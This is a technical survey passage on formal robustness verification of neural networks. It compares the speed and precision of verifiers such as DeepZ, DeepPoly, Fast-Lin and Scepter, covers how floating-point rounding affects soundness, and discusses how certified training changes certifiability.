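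Running times can be hard to compare even when they come from a single source. *ERAN*, the software page of ETH Zurich's SRI Lab, lists results for the lab's verifiers. At ε = 0.3, DeepPoly averaged 88 seconds per image on the MNIST network ConvBig, while PRIMA averaged 15.3 seconds on a ConvBig network of the same size. PRIMA does more work, since it starts from DeepPoly's analysis and adds constraints on groups of neurons, but it was faster because it ran the DeepPoly part on a graphics processor.

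The page's comparison of DeepZ with DeepPoly is more useful because both ran on the same large networks trained with DiffAI. On ConvBig, DeepPoly took 50, 61 and 88 seconds at ε = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, while DeepZ took 5, 7 and 17 seconds. DeepPoly proved 43% of the properties at ε = 0.3, compared with 37% for DeepZ, but the two proved the same percentage at 0.1, and DeepZ proved one percentage point more at 0.2. Which method is faster depends on the network. On a fully connected network with six layers of 100 neurons, the lab found DeepPoly both faster and more precise.

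### Fast-Lin against linear programming

Weng and colleagues made the most direct comparison between a fast method and linear programming. They ran Fast-Lin and a linear programming method that used the solver Gurobi on one processor core, with 100 MNIST images per test. For each image, they searched in at most 15 steps for the largest ε each method could certify. The linear programming method took its hidden-layer bounds from Fast-Lin and solved programs only for the final margin, so the comparison isolates the computation needed for that last step.

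| Network | Rival labels | Fast-Lin: ε | Fast-Lin: time | Linear program: ε | Linear program: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers of 1,024 | one, at random | 0.0308 | 0.16 s | 0.0339 | 20.8 s |
| 3 layers of 1,024 | one, at random | 0.0222 | 1.12 s | 0.0243 | 52.7 s |
| 3 layers of 1,024 | all nine | 0.0181 | 0.92 s | 0.0199 | 227 s |

Fast-Lin was 133, 47 and 248 times as fast as linear programming, and its certified ε was about 9% smaller each time. The last two rows show that testing all nine rivals made linear programming take about four times as long, because it solves a separate program for each rival, but did not slow Fast-Lin, which bounds all the scores together.

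Weng and colleagues report a speed-up of about two orders of magnitude or more. This is roughly right for L∞ regions on these larger networks, where the factors range from 42 to 248. Their abstract gives a wider range, from 33 to 14,000. The 14,000 figure comes from a tiny network with 20 neurons per layer and a region that instead limits the sum of all pixel changes. It also compares Fast-Lin with a slower form of linear programming that solves programs for the hidden neurons too.

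Solving linear programs at every layer gained little on the tiny networks. On the one with three layers, it raised the certified ε for L∞ regions from 0.0241 to 0.0246 but took 7.2 seconds instead of 0.29. Reluplex found the exact value, 0.068, in an average of 11.6 hours. On the networks with 1,024 neurons per layer, neither Reluplex nor linear programming at every layer was feasible. With four such layers, even solving linear programs for the final margin alone became too slow, while Fast-Lin took about two seconds.

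### Working backward from the output

Fast-Lin avoids the solver by substituting backward from the output, as Wong and Kolter's method does. DeepPoly and CROWN substitute backward too.

In the example network, a backward pass takes about 1.1 million multiplications per margin, or 10 million for all nine. Weng and colleagues accordingly compare the computation in each layer to the matrix products of a forward pass. But the backward pass also requires the bounds l and u of every hidden neuron. If the verifier computes those by backward substitution too, it must carry 500 expressions back from each of layers 2, 3 and 4, which takes another 963 million multiplications. The total is equivalent to about 850 forward passes, slightly more than DeepZ takes.

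The verifier can therefore cut the number of multiplications sharply only by using a faster method to compute the hidden-layer bounds. CROWN-IBP computes them by interval propagation and works backward only from the output. In the example, this takes about 13 million multiplications instead of 970 million. However, the interval bounds are looser, which can also loosen the final margin.

BoxPoly, a variant of DeepPoly, uses interval propagation to find neurons that are certainly stable and computes tighter bounds only for the rest. If interval propagation found 300 of the 500 neurons in each layer to be stable, the work of bounding hidden neurons would fall by 60%.

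Backward substitution also uses less memory. It creates no noise symbols, and the verifier can discard one layer's coefficients once it has replaced them with coefficients for the previous layer. The verifier can also process a few neurons at a time.

### Graphics processors and sparse coefficients

Backward substitution is mostly matrix products, which graphics processors (GPUs) can compute using thousands of parallel operations. GPUPoly, published in 2021, runs DeepPoly on a GPU, and the library auto_LiRPA supports several backward and interval methods.

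Both also use the structure of convolutions. A layer that applies one 3 × 3 filter to a 32 × 32 image and produces an output of the same size can be written as a full 1,024 × 1,024 matrix, which has about a million entries. Each output depends on at most nine pixels, so storing only the entries for those pixels takes about 9,000 numbers. The filter uses the same nine weights everywhere, so the layer itself can be stored as nine numbers.

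After a backward step through a ReLU, the windows remain but the sharing disappears, because different neurons can have different slopes. A step through another 3 × 3 convolution widens each window to 5 × 5. As Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) explain in *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks*, auto_LiRPA stores the coefficients as patches of the image, while GPUPoly stores only those for neurons that the architecture allows to matter. (The first author is Avaljot Singh. Gagandeep Singh, who led the work on DeepZ, is a co-author.)

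### Compiling a verifier from its rules

GPU libraries like these are hard to extend because researchers define an abstract transformer for one neuron at a time, but a fast program has to process whole layers as tensors, which are arrays with any number of dimensions. In *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks*, Singh, Sarita and colleagues (2025) present Neuton, a compiler that turns per-neuron definitions into tensor code. Researchers write the definitions in ConstraintFlow, a small language in which DeepPoly takes about 20 lines.

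The translation has three parts:

1. Neuton works out which dimensions each quantity needs. A list of n numbers can multiply an n × n table by rows or by columns, and both run without an error message. Only one matches the specification, and the other could produce false proofs.
2. It replaces common sequences of operations with faster equivalents. For instance, a literal translation of one backward step repeats two tables to the same size, multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results. A single matrix product gives the same answer.
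3. It stores coefficients in blocks that match the network's layers, with a compact format for each kind of block, such as a diagonal for a ReLU layer.

The second part can determine whether an analysis fits in memory. If we count values before and after each ReLU separately, a literal backward step for one hidden layer of the example network would create a table with 500 · 4,794 · 4,794 entries, or 11.5 billion numbers. At four bytes each, they would take up 46 GB. The matrix product returns only 2.4 million numbers.

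Singh and colleagues tested Neuton with eight analyses on 32 networks. Without the block format and the rewriting, the programs were 30 times slower on average, and many crashed or timed out. The compiler also makes it easier to try new designs such as SkipPoly, which matched DeepPoly's precision on all 32 networks and was at least as fast on half of them.

Neuton's developers describe its speed as competitive with hand-written libraries, but later measurements by an overlapping team are less favourable. The speed-ups reported there imply that, when running DeepPoly on a GPU, Neuton took nearly four times as long as auto_LiRPA on 28 small networks and nine times as long on seven medium ones.

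### Making the decisions once

Those measurements come from the 2026 paper, which introduces a successor called Scepter. Scepter addresses a delay in Neuton and similar programs. Before each multiplication, the CPU computes which blocks to combine and how to store the result, and the GPU often has to wait. These programs repeat this work for every image, even though most of it depends only on the network's architecture.

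Scepter makes these decisions once for each architecture. It runs through the analysis without any numbers, tracking only where nonzero coefficients could appear, and records the arithmetic that remains. In the one-filter example, it can determine without using the weights that two 3 × 3 convolutions produce 5 × 5 windows. The recorded arithmetic becomes a program that works for any weights and any region, as long as the input and batch sizes stay the same.

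One difficulty is that the original program checks which coefficients are nonzero before deciding what to substitute next. Scepter instead substitutes every neuron that the architecture allows to appear. The extra neurons have a coefficient of zero, so substituting them changes nothing. Singh and colleagues prove that the bounds are the same as the original program's in exact arithmetic. Some decisions, such as BoxPoly's choice of which neurons to refine, depend on the bounds, and Scepter leaves these decisions in the generated program.

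The evaluation covered eight analyses on 44 networks, using an NVIDIA A100 GPU with 80 GB of memory and a limit of 1,000 seconds per run. The table shows Scepter's speedup over other systems when running DeepPoly. Each figure is a geometric mean over the networks that both systems completed.

| Compared with | Under 10,000 neurons | 10,000 to 100,000 | 100,000 to 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuton | 32.0 | 25.8 | 30.7 |
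| auto_LiRPA | 8.5 | 2.9 | 2.0 |
| GPUPoly | 6.0 | 6.6 | 9.3 |

In the paper's tests, Scepter was 5.7 times as fast as auto_LiRPA overall, but 28 of the 41 networks in that comparison were small. On large networks, it was only about twice as fast. Its advantage over GPUPoly, however, increased with network size.

Profiling supports the explanation that the GPU had been waiting for decisions. For DeepPoly, Scepter cut the GPU's idle time by a factor of 128 compared with Neuton, but it cut the time spent moving data by a factor of only 2.3. Its peak memory use was also about a third of Neuton's, partly because it processes groups of neurons separately.

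Noise symbols take time and memory, so DeepZ could not handle networks as large as DeepPoly could. Scepter completed DeepPoly on VGG-16, an image classifier with 13.6 million neurons, while no other system in the test completed it on a network with more than about 968,000. The largest network on which Scepter completed DeepZ was ResNet18, with 558,000 neurons, which was still 7.8 times the previous best. A completed analysis produces bounds, but they may be too loose to prove robustness.

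On CPUs, with four cores per run, Scepter was 87 times as fast as the SRI Lab's ERAN software for DeepPoly and 522 times as fast for DeepZ. Both programs run the same analysis, so the difference is due entirely to implementation. These gaps are larger than most of the speed differences between methods in the original papers, which is another reason not to judge the methods by their published times.

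Computing bounds faster can also help a verifier prove more properties when it splits the input region and analyses each part separately. Singh and colleagues tested this on 80 stability properties of a neural network that controls a quadrotor, allowing 25 seconds for each. The splitting procedure proved all 80 with Scepter's DeepPoly bounds but only 12 with auto_LiRPA's, because it processed fewer than a fifth as many parts per second with auto_LiRPA. On a second set of 36 control problems, Scepter was 3.4 times as fast on the problems that both settled, but it settled only one more (33 versus 32).

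## Whether the proofs survive computer arithmetic

The proofs so far treat a network as a function on real numbers. Computers run networks in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds the result of most operations. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, points out that rounding affects both the deployed network and the verifier, which is also a numerical program. Rounding errors in either can produce a false certificate, even if the method is sound in exact arithmetic.

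### How the order of a sum can change a label

The 32-bit format keeps 24 binary digits, so just above 2²⁴ it can store only even numbers. The sum 2²⁴ + 1 lies halfway between two of them, and the usual rounding rule returns 2²⁴. Suppose a margin is the sum of 2²⁴, 1, −2²⁴ and −0.5, whose true value is 0.5:

| Order of addition | Format | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ − 0.5 | 32-bit | −0.5 |
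| 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 − 0.5 | 32-bit | 0.5 |
| 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ − 0.5 | 64-bit | 0.5 |

Only the first of the three computations gives the rival label the higher score. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) use similar sums in *No Soundness in the Real World* to argue that a deployed network is a different mathematical object from the one that verifiers analyse. The order of additions depends on the hardware, the software library and the number of images processed together, and parallel execution can change it from run to run.

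Ordinary networks rarely contain such extreme sums. To measure the usual effect of rounding, Murray tested a certifier that uses Lipschitz constants and computes in exact fractions, so any false certificate had to come from rounding in the network. On 32-bit networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion MNIST (small images of clothing), false certificates appeared only at Euclidean radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. With 16-bit arithmetic, the radii rose to between 4 × 10⁻⁴ and 9 × 10⁻³. A search among ordinary 8-bit images found no false certificates at the radii normally used for these networks, 0.141 to 0.3.

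When Murray altered the weights to magnify rounding errors, however, the search refuted 24 certificates on MNIST, 204 on Fashion MNIST and 370 on CIFAR-10 (7.9% of the certificates issued). The alterations reduced accuracy by less than two percentage points. Rounding is therefore a minor concern for a normally trained 32-bit network but a serious one for a network from an untrusted source.

### DeepZ's interval coefficients

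Rounding in the verifier can make an enclosure miss real outputs. Take DeepZ's ReLU rule for l = −1 and u = 2, where λ is 2/3 and μ is 1/3, and suppose the computer keeps three decimal places. Rounding to the nearest value gives

y = 0.667x + 0.333 + 0.333ε_new.

At x = −1, the largest value of this expression is −0.001. The ReLU returns 0 there, so the enclosure excludes the true output.

Singh and colleagues prevent this by storing every coefficient as an interval and rounding its lower end down and its upper end up, which is called outward rounding. In the example, λ becomes [0.666, 0.667] and μ becomes [0.333, 0.334]. The largest value at x = −1 is −0.666 + 0.334 + 0.334 = 0.002, so the enclosure contains 0 again.

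Outward rounding accounts for the error of each operation the verifier performs, but the network may add the same terms in a different order. Floating-point addition is not associative, so a different order can give a different sum. DeepZ therefore adds further error terms, following a 2004 technique by Miné. Singh and colleagues describe DeepZ as sound for floating-point arithmetic and state that Fast-Lin lacks this guarantee. Murray also considers DeepZ and DeepPoly sound for a network's floating-point execution.

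### Which deployed networks the guarantee covers

Szász and colleagues dispute that the guarantee holds in general. They prove that interval bounds, including zonotope bounds with Miné's error terms, always contain the exact real-number result of a sum. The bounds also contain the deployed network's result if the network adds in one fixed order and the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding. If the order is unknown or changes between runs, the deployed network can return a result outside the bounds.

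The first three terms of the example show why. A verifier that uses 32-bit interval arithmetic to compute 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 makes no rounding error and obtains [1, 1]. A network that adds the same terms in the order 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ returns 0, which is outside this interval. If the verifier had used the network's order, outward rounding would have turned 2²⁴ + 1 into [2²⁴, 2²⁴ + 2] and the final result into [0, 2], which contains both 0 and 1. DeepZ's extra terms widen the intervals, but Szász and colleagues prove that some sums still fall outside them.

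A verifier could cover every order by finding the orders that give the lowest and highest results. Sorting the terms from largest to smallest, by value or by absolute value, does not always find the lowest, and Szász and colleagues suspect that the problem is NP-hard. A cruder solution is to use the bound from classical error analysis. Whatever the order, the rounding error of a 32-bit sum of n terms is at most about (n − 1) · 2⁻²⁴ times the sum of their absolute values. For the three terms above, this allows an error of about 4, so the bounds are safe but wide, at roughly [−3, 5].

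Szász and colleagues also tested eight verifiers on MNIST networks that they had altered so that the assigned labels depend on the precision of the arithmetic or the order of additions. One network had an accuracy of 0.11% when a graphics processor ran it on single images in PyTorch, a common machine learning library, and 98.11% when it processed ten images at once. All eight verifiers missed a network whose altered behaviour appears in a precision other than the verifier's own. All eight detected the easiest of three order-dependent networks and missed the hardest, although none of the eight environments tested triggered the hardest one's altered behaviour. DeepZ, DeepPoly and the refined versions of both also detected the middle one. Szász and colleagues attribute this to luck, since wider intervals or a different order of additions can happen to produce bounds that include the bad output.

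These results limit DeepZ's claim to the network evaluated in exact arithmetic and to deployments whose arithmetic matches the verifier's. Its bounds do not necessarily hold on other machines that run the same weights.

### What it costs to account for rounding

Murray's own certifier issues a certificate only if the margin exceeds the largest change that the exact network's Lipschitz constant permits plus a bound on how far rounding can move the scores anywhere in the region. Rounding needs a separate term because a rounded network has no Lipschitz constant. Two inputs can be arbitrarily close together and still round to outputs a fixed distance apart. The method covers ReLU but not sigmoid or tanh, whose computation introduces rounding of its own.

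Murray compared this certifier with GPUPoly, the graphics processor version of DeepPoly. The table gives the percentage of test images that the network labelled correctly and each tool certified. EMNIST extends MNIST with handwritten letters. The "lenient" column comes from a modified GPUPoly that accounts for less rounding error than a full proof requires.

| Network | GPUPoly, exact | GPUPoly, 32-bit | GPUPoly, 32-bit lenient | Murray, exact | Murray, 32-bit |
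|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.09 | 90.46 | 96.73 | 95.40 | 95.31 |
| Fashion MNIST | 49.43 | 0.02 | 17.49 | 79.54 | 79.08 |
| CIFAR-10 | 41.26 | 0.02 | 3.00 | 35.95 | 27.52 |
| EMNIST-ByClass | 74.46 | 0.00 | 52.13 | 75.37 | 75.01 |
| EMNIST-Balanced | 54.54 | 0.00 | 0.69 | 71.25 | 70.06 |

GPUPoly loses almost all its certified images on four of the five networks because it adds a rounding allowance to each product in its analysis, and these allowances grow from layer to layer. The loss within each tool is better evidence than a comparison between the two, because they certify regions of different shapes and at least three of the networks come from earlier work on Lipschitz certification, which may favour Murray's method. The loss depends heavily on the number format. For networks that run in 64-bit arithmetic, both tools certified exactly the same images as in exact arithmetic.

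Many other verifiers do not account for rounding error. Murray reports that α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT, among others, assume exact real arithmetic both in the network and in their own computation.

### Why solvers are a weak point

A linear program proves robustness only if its true minimum is positive. As Yang and colleagues note, most solvers use floating-point arithmetic and return approximate solutions, which may not be optimal and may violate the constraints. The true minimum could therefore be below zero even if the solver reports 0.0001. A solver can also wrongly report that a set of constraints has no solution, which Planet and Reluplex would treat as proof that a case is impossible.

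A verifier can avoid trusting the reported minimum by keeping only the solver's dual multipliers and computing a bound from them itself. The earlier example minimised 2a + 3b subject to a + b ≥ 1, with a and b nonnegative. Its minimum is 2, and any multiplier m from 0 to 2 gives m as a valid lower bound. Suppose the solver returns m = 2.001, which is slightly too large, and reports a minimum of 2.001. If we also know that a and b are at most 10, we can write

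2a + 3b = m(a + b) + (2 − m)a + (3 − m)b ≥ 2.001 − 0.001 · 10 + 0 = 1.991.

The same calculation gives a valid bound for any nonnegative m, so a bad answer from the solver can make a proof fail but cannot produce a false one. The calculation must use exact fractions or outward rounding, but it is far shorter than solving the linear program. It also needs bounds on every variable, which a network verifier already has from interval propagation.

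Multipliers can also confirm that constraints have no solution. For example, adding x ≥ 1 and −x ≥ 0 gives 0 ≥ 1, which is impossible. The Farkas lemma guarantees that every unsolvable system of linear inequalities has multipliers that produce such a contradiction. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (Komendantskaya, 2025) describes how this was applied to Marabou, a complete verifier. Isac and colleagues reduced checking Marabou's proofs to the Farkas lemma plus a tree of the cases it considered. Their checker was a C++ program, so its own floating-point precision was open to doubt. Desmartin and colleagues then wrote a checker in Imandra, a theorem prover with arbitrary-precision arithmetic, and proved the checker correct. A proof checked this way doesn't rely on the solver being free of errors, but it still applies to the network computed with real numbers.

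Complete verifiers have produced false certificates in experiments. Murray credits Jia and Rinard (2021) with first showing that such verifiers can certify an input as robust although the network, run in floating point, labels a nearby input differently. Zombori and colleagues (2021) showed that numerical errors in a verifier's solver can let a deliberately prepared network pass as robust. When Szász and colleagues repeated this second test, three verifiers wrongly certified the network, including two that use an integer programming solver (MIPVerify and RefinePoly). DeepZ and DeepPoly, which bound the outputs without a solver, did not.

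### Whose verdicts are in doubt

Yang and colleagues call Reluplex, Planet and Sherlock unsound because all three rely on floating-point solvers. (Sherlock computes output ranges with local search and integer programming.) They also cite the Sherlock paper, which reports several false results from Reluplex. Those results support the charge against Reluplex, but the case against Planet and Sherlock rests on how their solvers work.

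Yang and colleagues make the same criticism of ReluVal's symbolic intervals, but they support it only by pointing to their discussion of solvers. That argument does not apply to ReluVal's interval propagation, which finds the extremes of each formula directly over the input box. ReluVal could still be unsound if it rounded its coefficients carelessly, but they give no evidence that it does.

Their own tool may have the same problem. They argue that it is sound because abstract interpretation encloses every behaviour and substitution computes affine steps exactly. Both points hold for real numbers, but the paper doesn't explain how the tool rounds. Suppose one layer computes y = 0.333x and the next computes z = 0.333y. The exact formula is z = 0.110889x, but a computer that keeps three decimal places would store z = 0.111x. For x in [1, 2], the stored formula gives z a lower bound of 0.111,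 although z can be as low as 0.110889. Even with a soundly rounded box or zonotope underneath, the tool would need interval coefficients or an equivalent safeguard for its formulas.

One result in their Reluplex experiment suggests that the issue also arises in practice. For the fourth input point of the aircraft network with δ = 0.05, Reluplex alone returned SAT after 1,236 seconds, meaning that it had found a violating input. With the SymBox bounds it returned UNSAT after 442 seconds, meaning that no such input exists. These results contradict each other. Reluplex may have returned a false counterexample, the bounds may have excluded a real one, or the table may contain an error.

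Both versions returned SAT at δ = 0.075 and UNSAT at δ = 0.025, so the true threshold could lie on either side of 0.05. Running the network on the input that Reluplex found would show whether the counterexample is real. The paper discusses only the running times in this table, and it counts the δ = 0.05 query towards the speed-up.

### Checking a certifier's rules automatically

Soundness can also fail before any rounding, if the rule for a layer is mathematically wrong. Researchers usually prove each rule by hand. Singh, Sarita and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers*, automate this with a tool called ProveSound. It takes rules written in ConstraintFlow, the language that the Neuton compiler also uses, and checks each one as follows:

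1. It creates a small symbolic network that contains only the neuron being computed and its inputs, with variables in place of all their values and bounds.
2. It adds any other neurons that the rule refers to, such as those in an input's upper formula.
3. It assumes that all the existing bounds are correct and applies the rule to obtain new ones.
4. It asks Z3, an SMT solver, whether the neuron's true value could ever lie outside the new bounds.

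If Z3 proves that no counterexample exists, the rule is sound for every network within the size limits, regardless of its number of layers. Such a check would reject the DeepZ formula as Jordan and colleagues printed it, because it omits the shift of the centre.

Singh and colleagues used ProveSound to check rules from interval propagation, DeepPoly, CROWN, DeepZ, RefineZono, Hybrid Zonotope and Vegas, a verifier that also works backward through the network. ProveSound verified DeepZ's ReLU rule in about half a second and its affine rule in 14 minutes, for layers of up to 2,048 neurons. It could handle max pooling over at most ten inputs at a time. It also found errors that the researchers had inserted at random into the rules.

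ProveSound does not verify the rules for sigmoid and tanh, because the resulting queries may be undecidable. It doesn't yet support relaxations that treat several neurons together, and the tested certifiers include neither AI2's joins nor symbolic propagation. When a certifier calls an external solver, as RefineZono and Vegas do, ProveSound assumes the solver's bound is valid, so it cannot detect the solver errors described above.

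The tool also checks a rule's ConstraintFlow description, not the code of a library such as ERAN, and its queries use real arithmetic. It can therefore confirm that DeepZ's parallelogram encloses the ReLU's graph, but not that the library's code rounds λ and μ in the right directions.

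## How training changes what can be certified

The share of images that a verifier can certify depends on the network's weights as well as the verifier's rules. One of the interval propagation examples had the scores x₁ + x₂ + 0.5 for the correct label and x₁ − x₂ for its rival, with both inputs in [0, 1]. Interval propagation showed only that the margin is at least −0.5, which is too low to certify the network. A network with the scores 2x₂ + 0.5 and 0 has the same margin at every input, so it is equally robust, but interval propagation gives it a lower bound of 0.5 and therefore certifies it.

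### AI2's comparison of defences

Gehr and colleagues used AI2 to compare three defences that use adversarial examples during training to make a network harder to attack. GSS, named after Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, penalises errors on images altered by an attack called the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). FGSM takes one step in a direction computed from the gradient. Ensemble, by Tramèr and colleagues, adds attacks computed on other networks. MMSTV, by Madry and colleagues, replaces the single step with many small ones, a procedure now usually called projected gradient descent (PGD).

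The AI2 paper compares an undefended MNIST convolutional network with versions trained using three defences, on 20 images picked at random. The region for each image was the line segment from the original to the point δ further along the FGSM direction, which a zonotope can represent exactly with one noise symbol. A binary search found the largest δ for which AI2 could prove that the label stays the same. The average was 0.026 without a defence, 0.031 with GSS, 0.042 with Ensemble and 0.209 with MMSTV.

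MMSTV ranked best by a wide margin, but a line segment is a very small part of an L∞ ball, and a proof for one covers only one direction of change. The averages also don't show whether MMSTV ranked best because its network keeps its labels over longer segments or because AI2 loses less precision on it.

### One architecture, three kinds of training

Singh and colleagues trained several architectures using ordinary training, a 22-step variant of PGD, and DiffAI, then ran DeepZ on the trained networks. DeepZ proved 95% of the properties at ε = 0.1 on the small MNIST convolutional network trained with DiffAI, and 75% at ε = 0.01 on its CIFAR-10 counterpart. On both datasets, it proved more properties with DiffAI than with ordinary training.

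Adversarial training had mixed effects. On a fully connected MNIST network with 3,010 hidden units, trained against attacks of size 0.3, DeepZ proved 95% of the properties at ε = 0.04. On the CIFAR-10 network of the same size, adversarial training made little difference. Weak training attacks probably don't explain this, since their sizes, 0.0078 and 0.0313, were well above the largest ε tested, 0.003.

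Later results show how large the gap can be between resisting attacks and being certifiable. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) trained a seven-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with PGD at ε = 2/255, or two brightness levels. Strong attacks failed on 72.41% of the test images, yet MN-BaB, a complete verifier, certified none of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. Ten images are a small sample, but the outcome was the same for all ten adversarially trained networks in the benchmark, across three datasets. Attacks test particular points, so adversarial training doesn't optimize the network for small enclosures.

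### How DiffAI trains a network

DiffAI makes the verifier part of the training procedure. For each training image, it performs these steps:

1. It encloses the perturbation region in a box or a zonotope.
2. It propagates the shape through the network with its current weights.
3. It computes the worst margin mₖ that the final shape allows against each rival label k.
4. It inserts these margins into the usual training loss, log(1 + Σₖ exp(−mₖ)), which is small only if all the margins are large.
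5. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights and changes the weights to lower it.

Backpropagation can differentiate the bounds almost everywhere because they are formulas in the weights, built from sums, products and maxima. If the shapes are sound, the loss computed from the bounds is an upper bound on the true worst-case loss over the region.

Suppose the scores in the opening example are cx₁ + x₂ + 0.5 and cx₁ − x₂, where c is a trainable weight. The margin is 2x₂ + 0.5 for every c, so c has no effect on the loss in ordinary or adversarial training. But interval propagation gives a worst-case margin of 0.5 − |c|, so gradient descent on the interval loss shrinks c from 1 towards 0. The proof succeeds once |c| is below 0.5, even though the network's answers have not changed.

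An affine layer multiplies the half-widths of the incoming intervals by the absolute values of the weights. Training can shrink the final box by reducing those weights, especially where large terms would cancel in the real network but not in interval arithmetic. It can also make more neurons always off. A ReLU that is always on passes on the full width of its interval, an unstable one passes on [0, u], and one that is always off outputs zero. Training therefore favours neurons that are always off, and DeepZ and linear programs also lose no precision at these neurons.

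Mao and colleagues found that certifiably trained networks have sparser activations, meaning that fewer neurons are on. On their interval-trained CIFAR-10 network at ε = 2/255, they certified 55.99% of the test images and attacks failed on 56.10%, so verification left only 0.11% undecided.

### The cost in ordinary accuracy

DeepZ's percentages leave out misclassified images, so they don't show how training affects the number of misclassifications. Work on certified training instead reports certified accuracy, the share of all test images that the network labels correctly and the verifier proves robust.

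With ordinary training, the network in *CTBENCH* labelled 91.27% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Interval training reduced this to 67.49% at ε = 2/255 and 48.51% at ε = 8/255, while PGD training reduced it only to 88.67% and 78.71%. Interval training loses accuracy partly because its boxes are loose and include outputs that the network can never produce. The loss penalises these outputs too, so training changes useful weights to exclude them. It can also leave some neurons always off, and those neurons cannot help to tell classes apart.

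Several techniques reduce the accuracy lost in certified training. To keep training stable, practitioners usually begin with the ordinary loss and then raise ε gradually from 0. Newer methods deliberately use a loss that is not an upper bound on the worst case. SABR runs an attack to find a point with high loss in the region and propagates only a small box around it. MTL-IBP takes a weighted sum of the loss at an attacked image (weight 1 − α) and the interval loss (weight α). The certificates remain valid because a sound verifier checks the finished network separately.

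These methods also rely on a stronger verifier after training. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, retrained networks with published settings for CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255 and checked them with CROWN alone. CROWN certified 53.21% of the images for interval training, 50.09% for MTL-IBP and 46.29% for SABR. The original MTL-IBP and SABR papers used complete verifiers and reported 63.24% and 62.84%, which would rank both methods above interval training. No verifier could certify more than 57.50% of the images for the interval-trained network, because attacks succeeded on the rest.

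### Why loose boxes train better

Experiments have repeatedly shown that training with a looser relaxation can give higher certified robustness, even though a tighter one penalises fewer impossible outputs. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same architectures with five relaxations and certified each network with the relaxation used to train it. They measured tightness as the area under the curve of certified robustness against ε on an ordinarily trained MNIST network, so a higher number means a tighter relaxation.

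| Relaxation | Tightness | Continuous | Low sensitivity | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.73 | yes | yes | 86.8% | 29.0% |
| hBox | 1.76 | no | yes | 83.7% | 20.0% |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | no | no | 75.4% | 24.3% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | yes | no | 69.8% | 22.8% |
| CROWN, DeepPoly | 3.36 | no | no | 70.2% | out of memory |

hBox keeps only the range [0, u] of an unstable neuron, as symbolic propagation does. CROWN-IBP (R) uses interval bounds for the hidden layers and CROWN for the output. Intervals did best in five of the six combinations of dataset and architecture tested. The exception was a fully connected network on FashionMNIST, where CROWN-IBP (R) reached 41.1% and intervals 40.4%.

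hBox is strictly tighter than intervals, so it certifies every image that intervals certify on the same network. The best possible weights for hBox must therefore be at least as good as the best for intervals, and the difficulty must be in finding them. Jovanović and colleagues propose two causes.

The first is discontinuity. Let x range over [−1, 1] and let h be the ReLU of x + w, where w is a trainable weight. For w just below 0, CROWN's smaller-area rule selects 0 as the lower line, so its lower bound on h + 1 is 1. For w just above 0, it selects x + w, and the bound drops to about 0. The gradient on either side does not reflect this jump, so gradient descent can step over it and fail to return. Interval bounds have no such jumps. DeepZ's bounds have none either, because its parallelogram shrinks smoothly to a line as a neuron becomes stable.

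DeepZ suffers from the second cause, sensitivity, or how complicated the bounds are as functions of the weights. When only the first layer's weights move along a line, interval bounds are piecewise linear. DeepZ's bounds are more complicated because its slope u/(u − l) is a ratio, and later layers combine many such ratios. For two hidden layers of 100 neurons, the resulting polynomials have a degree of up to 60,000 in the worst case. Such functions can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

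The five relaxations differ in several ways at once, so comparing them gives only weak evidence about causes. A more controlled experiment deliberately loosened interval bounds before each ReLU by up to a fixed amount ω. One version always added the full ω, which kept the bounds continuous. The others added a varying amount between 0 and ω, which made the bounds tighter but introduced discontinuities. At ω = 1, the continuous version certified 80.0% of the MNIST images. A version with few discontinuities certified 81.8%, and the one with the most certified only 57.0%. Tighter bounds therefore help in training, but enough discontinuities outweigh the benefit.

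Jovanović and colleagues tried many modifications to the tighter relaxations, but those that improved one property often harmed another, and none outperformed intervals. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) leaves the relaxation unchanged and smooths the loss by averaging it over random changes to the weights. Mao and colleagues were aware of that work and still considered intervals the most effective choice for training.

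### Certified accuracy in 2026

Kaulen and colleagues argue that reporting a single pair of accuracies per method is misleading, because every method can trade one for the other. They searched 300 settings per method and benchmark, then verified the best with α,β-CROWN for up to 1,000 seconds per image. For each method, the table gives the CIFAR-10 result with the highest certified accuracy among those they list.

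| Training | Ordinary, ε = 2/255 | Certified, ε = 2/255 | Ordinary, ε = 8/255 | Certified, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 69.18% | 55.99% | 50.98% | 35.35% |
| CROWN-IBP | 76.33% | 60.94% | 52.47% | 34.41% |
| SABR | 80.15% | 64.44% | 54.93% | 34.96% |
| MTL-IBP | 79.87% | 64.54% | 54.18% | 35.27% |

At the smaller radius, the newer methods considerably improve both certified and ordinary accuracy. At the larger radius, they only match the certified accuracy of plain interval training and gain a few points of ordinary accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at large radii has stalled. They also warn that these figures are too optimistic because they tuned on the test set, as is common in the field. When they tuned on held-out training images instead, the results were worse in nearly every case.

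The limit at ε = 8/255 may be specific to this family of methods. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes that SortNet, which uses a different architecture, does particularly well at this radius but is less competitive at smaller ones.

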